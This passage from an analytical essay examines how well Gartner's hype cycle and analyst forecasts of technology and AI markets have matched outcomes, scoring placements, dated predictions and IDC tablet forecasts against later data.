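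Expectations can raise capability too. Moore's law gave chip companies a shared target and a reason to keep investing, and their engineers found ways to reach it. Pollock and Williams stress that expectations alone don't produce a technology. If the engineers had failed, the industry would have spent the money without getting the chips. An AI spending forecast could likewise come true partly because people believed it, and its accuracy would then be weak evidence of how capable AI systems had become.

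### Telling bias from difficulty

Analysts can reply that technology forecasting is hard for everyone. Chapple largely makes this argument himself in Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. He writes that people in general overestimate the pace of change, that early sales are a poor guide to later ones, and that vendors keep asking for a single confident number when a range of scenarios would be more honest. He cites a 1980s review by Conrad Berenson and Steven Schnaars, which found that fewer than one in four technology forecasts from the previous 20 years had come true. But his list of reasons for the errors begins with the forecasters' enthusiasm for the technology and their material interest in its success.

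The difficulty of forecasting should, by itself, produce errors in both directions. If a firm's forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least 16 out of 20 being too high would be about 0.6%. But that figure is correct only if the errors are independent. Twenty forecasts made in 1999 would probably all have been too high because of the same stock-market crash, so together they would be little more evidence of bias than a single forecast. A fair test needs forecasts from many different years and markets.

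Even consistent errors in one direction wouldn't prove commercial bias, since people with nothing to sell can also be too optimistic. The best check is to compare the analysts with disinterested forecasters, such as academics, who predicted the same quantity at the same time for the same year. If analysts' forecasts were 60% too high on average and academics' were 55% too high, the cause is probably shared optimism or the difficulty of the forecast. If the academics' forecasts were only 10% too high, commercial interest is a much better explanation. The academics would need to have made their own estimates, however, because many people who write about technology markets start from the analysts' numbers.

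Recent forecasts of total IT spending have been too low, if anything. In February, Gartner expected spending to grow by 10.8% in 2026, but it raised the figure to 14.2% on 27 July (Gartner, 2026). A firm that always inflated its forecasts wouldn't often have to raise them, but one upward revision during an unusual boom doesn't show that Gartner's forecasts are normally unbiased.

### The points in dispute

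Someone deciding whether to trust an analyst's forecast about AI would need answers to four questions on which defenders and critics disagree.

- Do hype-cycle placements predict what happens next? Defenders think placements reflect what analysts learn from thousands of conversations with clients. Critics think they mostly reflect how much people are talking about a technology.
- How far do market-size forecasts miss, and in which direction? If commercial bias is strong, most forecasts should be too high. If the forecasts are strongly self-fulfilling, the errors should be small.
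- Does spending on AI track what AI systems can do?
- Do expert surveys and trend extrapolation do better? A flawed forecast may still be worth using if the alternatives are worse.

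## Whether a hype-cycle placement predicts what happens next

When Gartner places a technology at the peak of the hype cycle, it implies that disappointment will follow and the technology may then recover and reach mainstream use. Researchers can check this by following technologies through old charts or by comparing the charts with other data such as news coverage, but few have done either. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had found little experimental support for the curve, and *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) still reported few systematic tests with real-time data.

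The chart has one well-known success, but Gartner's charts have covered nearly 2,000 technologies, so one success is weak evidence of how often a placement is right. Jackie Fenn told Pollock and Williams, in an interview for their book *After Hype* (2026), that a colleague had used the chart in 1999 to predict the dot-com bust of 2001, which she called a "really nice validation".

### How fast technologies move along the curve

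Gartner revises its charts every year, so researchers can follow a technology from one placement to the next. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, did this with the charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. The first and last of these charts are six years apart. Linden and Fenn thought that a technology normally took five to eight years to go through all five stages. If the stages are equally long, one that takes eight years would move nearly four stages between the first chart and the last:

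6 years × 5 stages / 8 years = 3.75 stages

A technology that takes 20 years to finish the cycle would move only 1.5 stages in six years. Six years of charts can therefore test Gartner's shorter estimates, but they can't show whether a slow technology will finish the cycle.

The difference between an eight-year cycle and a 20-year one would matter a great deal to anyone using a placement to time an investment. A technology halfway through the peak has two and a half stages left before the plateau, which would take four years in the shorter cycle and ten in the longer one. An investor who expected the shorter cycle could therefore be six years early.

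These figures would change if some stages last longer than others. If technologies spend most of their time in one or two stages, how far they move in six years depends heavily on their position on the first chart.

An average speed can also be a poor guide to how long a technology takes to complete the cycle. Suppose half the technologies on a chart moved at 0.5 stages a year and the other half never moved. The average would be 0.25 stages a year, which implies a 20-year cycle, but half would finish in 10 years and the rest would never finish.

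Energy is probably an unusually slow sector as well. Power stations run for decades, and a utility can't replace one as easily as an office replaces its software, so results from energy may be weak evidence about software. But adoption can be slow outside energy too. Mark Raskino told The Irish Times that customer relationship management had taken about 20 years to become normal in business. His range of 10 to 30 years for the whole cycle is so wide that few results could contradict it, and it would be of little use to most buyers.

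Placements also aren't an independent measure of progress, because Gartner's own analysts choose them. One analyst told Pollock and Williams that "we never go backwards," meaning that Gartner leaves a premature placement alone until the market catches up. Gartner has made exceptions, including two AI entries in 2024. Still, a reluctance to move technologies back would tend to make the average pace on the charts look faster, because the charts omit corrections that should have counted as backward steps.

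The same analyst said that less experienced colleagues tend to move technologies forward every year, sometimes without evidence of wider adoption. Clients have noticed the results, and one complained that Gartner had said a technology would move at a certain speed, and that his company had bought it early and been unable to deploy it.

Some technologies leave the charts before the last stage, but they haven't necessarily failed, because Gartner also removes technologies to make room for others. Another analyst told Pollock and Williams that technologies now have a maximum "shelf life" of three years on the chart, after some "perennial favourites" had stayed for much longer. This rule may not have applied to the energy charts, but where it does apply, newer charts are harder to test, because even in an eight-year cycle a technology would move fewer than two stages before Gartner removed it.

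Readers can't easily tell why a technology has disappeared from Gartner's hype-cycle chart. When Gartner dropped big data, some commentators wondered whether the technology had progressed more slowly than expected. If Gartner gave a reason for each removal, readers would not have to guess, and its record would be much easier to score.

### How many technologies complete the cycle

If most technologies eventually completed the hype cycle, that would support the model even if they moved through it slowly. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for evidence of hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and reported "incongruences connected with the reports of Gartner".

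Searching for the hype-cycle pattern is difficult because there is no agreed rule for how far expectations must fall to count as a trough or rise to count as a recovery. With a loose enough rule, almost any bumpy line will qualify. Dedehayir and Steinert suggest that researchers could instead look for a peak, disappointment and recovery within existing models of technology life cycles, without assuming that every technology shows all three.

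Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after finding no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts. He reviewed more than 200 technologies from Gartner's yearly chart of emerging technologies. More than 50 had appeared only once, and about a fifth had vanished without becoming mainstream. Some major technologies had never been on the chart.

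The review covered every emerging-technology chart from 2000 to 2016. Icon Ventures said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well." *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes Mullany's conclusion that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe in the cycle because they remember that technologies in use today were once overhyped, but forget the ones that disappeared.

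Mullany's count depends on his own judgement in several places. Gartner sometimes renames a technology or merges it into a broader entry, so he had to decide whether the new entry was the same technology. If he treated some renamed entries as new, he would have overcounted the technologies that appeared only once. He also had to decide which technologies were important enough that Gartner should have listed them. Having a second person code the same charts without seeing his results would show how much these choices matter. Still, many cases would have to be decided differently for his results to be evidence that most technologies follow the curve.

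Leaving an important technology off the hype cycle is a different error from misplacing it. A Gartner analyst admitted to Pollock and Williams that he couldn't remember the firm, or anyone else, recognising how important the smartphone would be, and Gartner now tells new analysts to "remember the smartphone". Analysts also leave out technologies they don't think are relevant to their clients. A technology's absence from the chart is therefore very weak evidence that it won't matter.

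In August 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, it estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation to excitement, then to despondency, and finally to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten technologies that fall into the trough do not rise again.

These two estimates together imply a third. If four in ten technologies recover from the trough, and those that recover make up a fifth of all technologies, then about half of all technologies fall into the trough in the first place:

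0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

This assumes that every technology that recovers becomes widely used. The other half either became popular without a bust or never got far enough to have one. The Economist cites cloud computing and social media as technologies that grew fairly steadily. Its examples of technologies that went from boom to bust and have not recovered so far include carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers.

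The estimate is a particular problem for people who treat a placement in the trough as a signal to buy. If only 40% of technologies recover and an investor loses everything on the rest, the successful investments have to return 2.5 times the original stake for the investor to break even. Some investors do achieve that, but they would need to know which technologies will recover, and they can't learn that from a placement in the trough alone.

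The Economist's numbers are rough. The magazine combined Gartner's placements with its own calculations, but didn't describe those calculations in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. In the same article, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania warned that hype-cycle data is "vibe-based". Some of the technologies that hadn't recovered by 2024 may also have needed more time, so the true share that never recovers could be noticeably lower than six in ten. In a 20-year cycle with stages of equal length, going from the middle of the trough to the plateau would take six years.

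Even so, The Economist's estimate fits Mullany's conclusion that the median technology doesn't follow the cycle. The Economist was extending his work and both relied on Gartner's charts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. But nobody appears to have found that most technologies complete the cycle. A forecaster who knows only that a technology has just appeared on a chart should probably expect it not to go through all five stages.

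### The study of 151 technologies

Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen took a more favourable view of the charts in *Picking the ICT technology winners* (2020). They analysed 151 technologies from Gartner's hype cycles of 2008 to 2017 and identified ten winners, led by augmented reality, human augmentation and quantum computing. This appears to be evidence that the charts can help people choose successful technologies.

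Kaivo-Oja and colleagues ranked each technology using information in the hype cycles, then used those ranks to calculate several indices, including a "technology power index". The highest-ranked technologies are therefore the ones that did best on Gartner's own charts. Quantum computing came third, although hardly any organisation had a practical use for it in 2017. The ranking may be a good summary of what Gartner considered important over the decade, but using it to show that Gartner was right would be circular.

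A better test would record the years-to-plateau estimate for every technology on an old chart, such as the one for 2008. Researchers would then use surveys or sales data to find when each technology reached Gartner's adoption threshold, and count those that never did. Finally, they would compare Gartner's errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that every technology takes 15 years. If Gartner did no better than the rule, its placements and estimates would have added nothing for a reader trying to predict when adoption would come.

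None of the studies above does this. They give stronger evidence that the general pattern is unreliable than of how wrong Gartner's individual estimates were. Most technologies could fail to follow the curve while Gartner's analysts still judged fairly well which ones would reach mainstream use within five years, but nobody has shown that the analysts can do this.

### Measuring expectations with news and searches

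Steinert and Leifer also checked whether expectations rose and fell when the chart indicated, for three of the 46 energy technologies: tidal power, solar panels, and a type of power plant that turns coal into gas before burning it. They counted news articles to measure each technology's visibility and used search requests to measure public interest. After comparing the results with Gartner's method, they wrote that they "must strongly criticize the existing approach". They recommended that Gartner base the chart on an explicit mathematical model, so its analysts could calculate placements from data.

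Three technologies are too few to show how often placements are wrong, and a news count is only an indirect measure of expectations. An article about a bankrupt tidal-power company raises the count as much as one about a promising new turbine, so coverage could stay high through the trough. Gartner says the chart's vertical axis measures expectations, so it could fairly object to a test that counts articles regardless of their tone. The objection is weaker for older charts that label this axis "visibility", since news counts are a reasonable measure of that.

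*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* recommends scoring social media posts on a continuous scale from negative to positive and tracking the scores over time. This would separate excitement from bad publicity. But people who post about a technology may view it quite differently from the companies that decide whether to buy it, and Gartner's clients are mostly companies.

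Studies of AI have the same difficulty. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes research using public data, which found that AI's popularity was growing when, according to the hype cycle, AI should have been entering the trough. This is evidence against the predicted fall if popularity is a good measure of expectations, but it may not be. Millions of people can start using a product in the same year that its early customers decide it isn't as good as they had hoped.

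Testing placements against search data can also be circular. One of Gartner's analysts told Pollock and Williams that the information behind placements includes "looking at Google Trends", a public tool that shows how often people search for a term. If analysts place a technology at the peak partly because searches are high, a peak in the search data doesn't independently confirm the placement. A better test is whether placements predict search levels over the next few years more accurately than a forecaster who has seen only the same search data.

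### How the curve can appear without better technology

Even when expectations rise, fall and recover as the chart predicts, the technology may not have improved. Fenn attributed the recovery to the technology maturing, which would make a recovery evidence of progress. Several researchers have built models to test whether expectations can recover without the technology maturing.

*Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) keeps Fenn's division between hype and maturity but models only the hype. It represents a population whose opinions of a new technology depend on one another's, and studies how unmet expectations can lead to sudden collective disillusionment. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* uses a simpler mathematical model for technologies that grow out of scientific research, and also gets curves resembling Gartner's. It compares the model with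 publication data on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens, and finds agreement "at least at a qualitative level". This result is modest because many different models can roughly match one curve.

Akiyama, Long and Yoshida (2026) show in *Mirage of maturity* that social dynamics alone can generate the whole hype-cycle curve, including the recovery. In their account, expectations can rise from the trough even if the technology is no more mature than before.

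A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how this could happen. Suppose that a technology deserves a score of 50 out of 100 and never gets any better or worse. Expectations start at zero. Each year, people are influenced by two things. They follow the recent trend, so that 80% of last year's change repeats itself, and their own experience moves them halfway from their current expectations towards the score that the technology deserves:

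next year = this year + 0.8 × (last year's change) + 0.5 × (50 − this year)

Expectations rise to 25 in the first year and about 58 in the second. They are already too high by then, but people see enthusiasm growing around them and become more enthusiastic themselves. Expectations peak at 83 in year four. Then experience begins to outweigh the trend, and once expectations start falling, the trend makes them fall faster. They drop to 29 in year eight, well below what the technology justifies, then recover to 49 by year ten.

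The technology is exactly as good in year ten as it was in year one, and the numbers recovered only because people had become too pessimistic. But an analyst who saw the peak, trough and slope in these numbers might well tell clients in year ten that the technology had matured.

How much a real recovery tells an observer depends on how often technologies recover without improving. Suppose that half of the technologies in the trough are improving and that 80% of those recover. If only 10% of the others recover, then a technology that has recovered has an 89% chance of being one that improved:

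(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

If 60% of the others recover, the chance is 57%, barely more than the 50% the observer started with. Akiyama, Long and Yoshida's result shows that recovery without improvement is possible, but a model can't show how common it is without data on real technologies.

*Modeling Hype*, a conference abstract, describes a model that supports Fenn's explanation. The model links expectations and media attention to adoption and investment, which in turn improve the technology. In preliminary simulations, expectations overshoot, adoption slows when performance disappoints, and a recovery follows as the technology gets better. The depth of the trough depends strongly on how quickly the media react and people adjust their expectations. The model hasn't yet been fitted to industry data.

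Both explanations can therefore produce the same curve, so we can't distinguish them by its shape alone. Gartner's placements also use other evidence, and Linden and Fenn wrote that maturity counts for more in the later stages. The analyst who said Gartner never moves technologies backwards also said that they shouldn't move forward without real evidence, such as increased adoption. A placement on the slope is more informative if the analysts followed this rule than if they mainly noticed that clients had become enthusiastic again, but the chart doesn't show which they did.

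The best evidence of whether a technology has matured is measurements of the technology itself. For tidal power, these could include the cost of a unit of electricity and how many hours a year the turbines run. If costs had halved since the trough, that would be a good explanation for the new optimism, but if they hadn't changed, the optimism might be no better founded than it was at the peak.

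## How Gartner placed AI and what it predicted about it

Gartner's hype cycles have included AI since the first one in 1995, and researchers measure AI's capabilities more closely than those of most technologies. Readers can therefore compare Gartner's AI placements with the state of the technology at the time.

The table below follows seven AI technologies through Gartner's annual chart of emerging technologies and its specialised charts for AI, generative AI and AI agents. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code. A technology can be on one chart but not another. In 2025, for example, the news site BigDATAwire reported that Gartner had dropped generative AI from the emerging-technologies chart, but it was still on the AI chart.

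| Technology | Placements, with years to plateau where reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 1995: near the plateau. 2003: slope in call centres, trough on desktop computers | Matched professional transcribers on a test of phone calls in 2016 |
| Virtual assistants | 2014: 10 years or less. 2026: close to the plateau | Nearly half of American adults used voice assistants by 2017 |
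| Deep learning | 2016: machine learning at the peak. 2017: deep learning at the peak, 2 to 5 years | Breakthrough in image recognition in 2012 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 2014: at or near the peak. 2016: still on the chart | First driverless taxi service open to the public in 2020 |
| Generative AI | 2020: first listed. 2023: peak, 2 to 5 years. 2025: trough. 2026: applications on the slope | ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 800 million weekly users by October 2025 |
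| AI agents | 2025: peak. 2026: peak | 17% of organisations had deployed them by 2026 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2017: more than 10 years. 2024: more than 10 years. 2025: moved backwards, still more than 10 years | The 2017 estimate allows arrival from 2027 onwards |

### The older placements

Speech recognition is the clearest error in the table. Gartner's 1995 chart placed it close to the plateau, but Mullany's review of the charts, extracted in Machine Learning Times, lists it among technologies that took decades longer to mature. A comment in *Technology adoption swerve* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion of the same review, dates human-level recognition to about 2016. In 2016, Microsoft reported that its system made no more mistakes than professional transcribers on recorded phone conversations.

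Human-level accuracy is a harsh standard for a chart about adoption, since a call centre can use software that is less accurate than a typist. Gartner's 2003 placement is better evidence that the 1995 one was wrong. In 2003, Linden and Fenn still put desktop speech recognition in the trough. If they were right, the 1995 placement was more than eight years too early for that use.

Whether Gartner was right about virtual assistants depends on what the term means. According to Pew Research Center's *Chart of the Week*, Gartner's 2014 chart placed question-answering systems like Apple's Siri at or near the peak, and gave virtual personal assistants ten years or less to reach the plateau. In 2017 Pew found that 46% of American adults used voice assistants, so if Siri counts as a personal assistant, the prediction came true years early. But Gartner listed the two separately in 2014, which suggests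 that it meant something more capable. In Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026), assistants like ChatGPT have still not reached the plateau, but are expected to "soon".

Gartner did better with autonomous vehicles, which it placed at or near the peak in 2014. Disappointment did follow. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed theirs, Argo AI, in 2022. The placement was probably a few years early, because large companies were still paying billions for self-driving start-ups in 2016 and 2017. The technology also kept improving while investors lost patience, and Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020.

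### Deep learning and large language models

Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, trains networks with many layers of simple computing units. Its breakthrough came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Gartner didn't add deep learning to its emerging-technologies chart until 2017, when it entered at the peak. The 2014 chart did include self-driving cars and question answering, both of which deep learning would transform.

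Machine learning, the broader field, appeared a little earlier. O'Reilly's *Why artificial intelligence is different from previous technology waves* lists it among several AI entries on the 2016 chart. One of Gartner's specialised charts may have included deep learning before 2017. But someone who relied on the firm's best-known chart would have learned about deep learning five years late, when Google and its rivals were already using it in products with hundreds of millions of users.

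Gartner did better with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. It first put generative AI on the emerging-technologies chart in 2020. *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner's AI hype*, a review by the software company Pragmatic Coders, reports that foundation models were near the peak on the 2022 AI chart. Foundation models, which include large language models, are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Gartner published the 2022 chart months before ChatGPT's release that November, so its clients had some warning. AI researchers had known since at least 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, that these systems could do a surprising range of things.

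But the placement itself was misleading. A technology near the peak is supposed to disappoint people soon, but expectations of language models rose far higher over the following year. A company that held off on language models in the summer of 2022 because it expected a slump would have been badly prepared for 2023.

Gartner could fairly say that "near the peak" left room for a further rise, but the chart can't show how large a rise, because every technology follows the same curve with the same height. Foundation models and a minor office gadget would both appear just below the peak, even if one was about to attract a thousand times as much money and attention. Gartner's full reports rate each technology's potential benefit separately, and those ratings would be a better place to check whether Gartner recognized an important technology early.

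### What happened during the trough

AI's recent trough began in 2024 with cloud AI services, which let customers rent AI over the internet. Many headlines suggested that Gartner had placed a broader technology there. Campus Technology's *Gartner Predicts Wave of Abandoned AI Projects* (2024), for example, said that "AI hit rock bottom". One of Gartner's reasons for the placement was that vendors and users had problems with service capacity. A capacity shortage usually means that demand exceeds supply, so it is an unusual sign of a technology in decline.

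Generative AI was also sliding into the trough in 2025, according to the Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’*. Spotlight AR's *Key findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* attributed the slide to governance problems and the difficulty of proving business value.

Progress in AI capability didn't slow down. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language and some solutions took days. In summer 2025, when Gartner put generative AI in the trough, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard. They worked from the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit. Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran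 said in 2026 that generative AI techniques "continue to evolve at an unprecedented pace".

Adoption kept growing as well. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Spending was also expected to rise, with Gartner (2026) forecasting in July that the market for AI platforms and models would grow by 63% this year. None of the three fell, though all might have grown even faster if executives had been happier.

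The trough coincided with many complaints about returns. According to BigDATAwire's *AI Hype Cycle* (2025), Gartner found that the average company had spent about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, but fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 managers of IT infrastructure and operations in late 2025. They reported that 28% of their AI uses fully succeeded and met expectations for returns, while 20% failed outright, leaving about half in between. In October 2026, Moore (2026) reported Gartner's finding that just 3% of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals.

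None of these surveys shows that satisfaction had fallen, because each covers a single year. A Gartner survey of 822 business leaders in late 2023 had much more positive results, with average reported cost savings of 15.2% and productivity gains of 22.6%. But it measured benefits among early adopters, who had probably chosen the most promising uses. Gartner's placement seems to have matched executives' mood fairly well, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean that AI had stopped improving or spreading.

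Some products also spent only a short time in the trough. Chi-gyu Hwang of the Korean news site Digital Today, citing The Register, reported in 2026 that Gartner had put generative AI applications such as coding assistants on the slope. None of the 30 technologies on that chart had reached the plateau, even though more than half of the target market had already adopted some of them.

That is hard to reconcile with Gartner's definition, under which the plateau starts at about 20% adoption. Hwang describes the plateau more strictly, as the stage when a technology has settled down after two or three generations and has proven benefits. In August 2023, Gartner expected generative AI to reach the plateau within 2 to 5 years, between August 2025 and August 2028. But in a McKinsey survey from spring 2023, a third of respondents already said their organisations used it regularly. By the 20% threshold,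 generative AI had reached the plateau more than two years before the earliest date Gartner predicted, at least among companies like those in the survey. It still didn't meet Hwang's description in the middle of 2026.

### Expectations and readiness

Gartner says that its placements concern expectations and value to organisations, which is a good answer to critics who say the 2025 placement was wrong because the models were improving. In the notes to a chart for China, *2026年中国数字技术与战略技术成熟度曲线* (2026), the firm explains that the horizontal axis relates expectations to an innovation's proven value over time. In the Gartner talk *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, the speaker describes the trough as the place "where we figure out how to make something work or not".

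A model can improve quickly while companies struggle to use it. A bank that wants AI to handle loan applications has to connect it to old databases, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A better model helps only a little with most of this. The Financial Times similarly argues that higher productivity will require changes in corporate culture and working practices. In October 2026 Gartner said that concerns about generative AI had moved from the capability of models to the reliability of applications and the return on investment.

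AI agents show the same gap. Gartner placed them at the peak in 2025 and, that same year, named them among the technologies to watch on its emerging-technologies chart (Gartner, 2025). Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still places them at the peak, but says that most deployments have a narrow scope and that fully autonomous agents aren't ready for most business uses. This is a judgement about what companies can safely hand over to agents, and it could be correct even if agents did very well on tests of difficult software work.

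Saying that placements describe expectations and readiness doesn't excuse every error. The 1995 placement of speech recognition was wrong about readiness too, and the disagreement over the plateau concerns adoption, which Gartner says it measures. And if placements do describe expectations and readiness, people who want to know how capable AI will be have little reason to cite them.

In both 2017 and 2025, Gartner estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more than 10 years away. Over those eight years, the earliest arrival date its estimate allowed also moved eight years, from 2027 to 2035. BigDATAwire reported that AGI "slid backward on the curve" in 2025, which is another exception to the analysts' supposed rule that a technology never moves back.

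Over the same period, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to solving Olympiad problems. Gartner's analysts may have decided that this made no difference to when companies would adopt AGI. Or they may have cut their private estimates from, say, 40 years to 12, which would leave AGI in the same "more than 10 years" band. The chart doesn't show which happened, so the repeated rating is a poor argument that AGI is still far away.

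### Scoring the dated predictions

Gartner's dated predictions about AI are easier to compare with events. The six below each have a number, a deadline no later than the end of 2026, and wide news coverage. They aren't a random sample, because journalists prefer surprising predictions, and Gartner's ordinary ones may well do better. Predictions are marked "met" or "missed" based on evidence from outside Gartner, and "untestable" if nobody has published suitable data.

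| Published | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | AI will create 2.3 million jobs and eliminate 1.8 million | 2020 | Untestable |
| October 2023 | More than 80% of enterprises will have used generative AI models or deployed applications built on them | 2026 | Probably met among large companies |
| February 2024 | Traditional search-engine volume will drop by 25% | 2026 | Probably missed |
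| July 2024 | Companies will abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept | End of 2025 | Probably met |
| August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific AI agents | End of 2026 | Untestable |
| October 2025 | "Death by AI" legal claims will exceed 2,000 | End of 2026 | Untestable so far |

The prediction about abandoned projects has the best outcome data. In a survey published in 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence found that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept (small trials run before committing to a full project) before they reached production. The survey covered all AI, not only generative AI, but 46% is far enough above the 30% in Gartner's prediction that the prediction was probably correct.

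Gartner's (2024) prediction that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects wasn't bold. It gave four possible reasons for abandonment: poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs or unclear business value. Those cover most of the reasons a company might drop any software project. The figure was also cautious compared with Gartner's 2015 prediction that companies would abandon 60% of big data projects at the pilot stage through 2017. Abandoning a trial isn't necessarily a failure, either. Gartner put the cost of deploying generative AI at $5 million to $20 million, depending on the approach, and a company that learns from a cheap trial that it shouldn't spend this much has used the trial well. Gartner's newer prediction, that at least half of generative AI projects will overrun their budgets through 2028, isn't very bold either, because large IT projects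 have a long history of overruns.

The prediction that 80% of enterprises would use generative AI was probably correct, because any enterprise that had ever used a generative AI model counted. McKinsey found that 71% of respondents' organisations were using generative AI regularly by the second half of 2024, and the share that had ever tried it must have been higher. Stricter measures give much lower numbers. The US Census Bureau, whose survey includes small firms, found in mid-2025 that about 9% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services. Gartner's own survey found that only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach.

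Gartner's starting figure also made the prediction look bolder than it was. The firm said fewer than 5% of enterprises met its definition in 2023, so reaching 80% would take at least a sixteenfold increase. But in McKinsey's survey from that spring, regular use was already at about a third, and 80% is about two and a half times that.

The search prediction seems to have failed. Gartner expected people to take their questions to chatbots instead of search engines. The marketing research firm SparkToro estimated that people made about 22% more Google searches in 2024 than in 2023. If search volume in 2023 was 100, it was about 122 in 2024, and a 25% drop from the 2023 level would require it to fall to 75:

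1 − 75/122 = 0.39

Search volume would therefore have had to fall by 39% in two years. That is possible, but Google, which handles roughly nine in ten searches, has given no sign of such a drop. Gartner was right that people would take up chatbots quickly, but it probably erred in assuming that each chatbot question would replace a search. Google has also added AI-written answers to its results, which makes it less clear what "traditional" search means.

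No such data exist for the jobs prediction, because no statistical agency records whether AI created or eliminated a job. The pandemic also changed employment in 2020 by far more than the net half a million jobs Gartner expected AI to add.

Whether 40% of enterprise applications now include agents depends on whose definition of an agent is used. *AI agents hit reality check* (2026), a February blog post, repeated the prediction but had no count of applications. Two months before making the prediction, Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. The 40% figure would be almost out of reach by that standard, but might be easy to reach if vendors' own labels are accepted. Nobody appears to have published a count of the legal claims either, and the deadline is only weeks away.

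Two of the three predictions with outcome data were probably correct, and both were worded in a way that made them likely to come true. None of the six predictions was about what AI systems would be able to do.

Forrester and IDC have made similar predictions, which are no easier to score. In 2016 Forrester predicted that AI and robots would eliminate 6% of American jobs, or nearly nine million, by 2021, starting with customer service. At the end of 2021, American employers had more people on their payrolls than when Forrester made the prediction, and unemployment was below 4%. Forrester was almost certainly wrong, although new jobs could in theory have offset losses on that scale.

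IDC predicted in 2017 that 75% of commercial enterprise applications would use AI by 2021. Nobody can check that prediction without a rule for what counts as using AI. An email program with a machine-learning spam filter would count under a loose rule, and such filters were already common in 2017.

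## How far market-size forecasts missed before the AI boom

Market-size forecasts are easier to score than most dated predictions because each predicts a quantity that someone later measures. But nobody appears to have published a full audit of Gartner's or IDC's market forecasts. The evidence comes from a few reviews of technology forecasts in general, a yearly comparison of chip-market forecasts, and individual cases.

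### The audits

"Growth Market Forecasting Revisited", a 1986 review by Schnaars and Berenson, found that fewer than one in four forecasts succeeded, according to Influencer Relations. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes*, puts the success rate at about 20%. Neither account includes the number of forecasts or Schnaars's definition of a success.

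*Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a blog post of passages from the book, includes an executive's 1968 prediction that sales of fax machines would reach 500,000 within a few years. Businesses were using 4,000 at the time, and sales were still below 300,000 in 1987. The forecast was wrong by well over a decade, but the executive was right that fax machines would become a large business. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, a related post, argues that many of the failed predictions had the timing wrong and the vision right. This is a weak defence of a market-size forecast, because such a forecast is about a particular year.

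Some of the markets in the book never took anything like the predicted form. In 1969 the Institute for the Future told AT&T to expect 3 million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, with revenue of $5 billion. Customers liked the picture telephone but wouldn't pay for it.

Few of these forecasts could have come from analyst firms. Schnaars drew on a study by the engineering company TRW, Herman Kahn's book *The Year 2000*, business magazines and corporate reports. Most of these dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and Gartner wasn't founded until 1979. The success rate he found is a reasonable base rate for excited predictions about new products, but it's weak evidence about the firms that sell forecasts today.

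Schnaars also made an exception for computers. He called most growth forecasts "grossly optimistic" but thought that even boastful predictions about computers had usually come true, at least until the mid-1980s. Later reviews found something similar. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* checked 100 forecasts that Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. About 80% of those on computing and communications were right, compared with 50% or less in every other field. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though its data didn't explain why.

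This is less encouraging for analyst firms, which mostly cover computing, than it sounds, because Kahn and Wiener were predicting which inventions would exist by the end of the century, not how much people would spend on them in a given year. Schnaars praised the computer pioneer John Mauchly for predicting in 1962 that businessmen would carry computers in their pockets by the 1980s. IDC would have had to predict how many, and it could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten even though the product did arrive.

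### IDC's tablet forecasts

IDC's forecasts for tablet computers were too low at first and then much too high. In September 2011 IDC raised its forecast of that year's shipments from 53.5 million to 62.5 million. According to BetaNews' *You can't trust IDC's 2016 tablet forecast, or any other* (2012), the outcome was 70.9 million. The log error of the revised forecast was

ln(62.5/70.9) = −0.13

which means it was 12% too low with only a third of the year left.

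IDC also raised its forecast for 2016 tablet shipments three times during 2012. It later counted about 175 million, so the errors were as follows:

| Vintage | Forecast for 2016 | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | about 198 million | +0.12 |
| June 2012 | 221.1 million | +0.23 |
| September 2012 | 261.4 million | +0.40 |
| December 2012 | 282.7 million | +0.48 |

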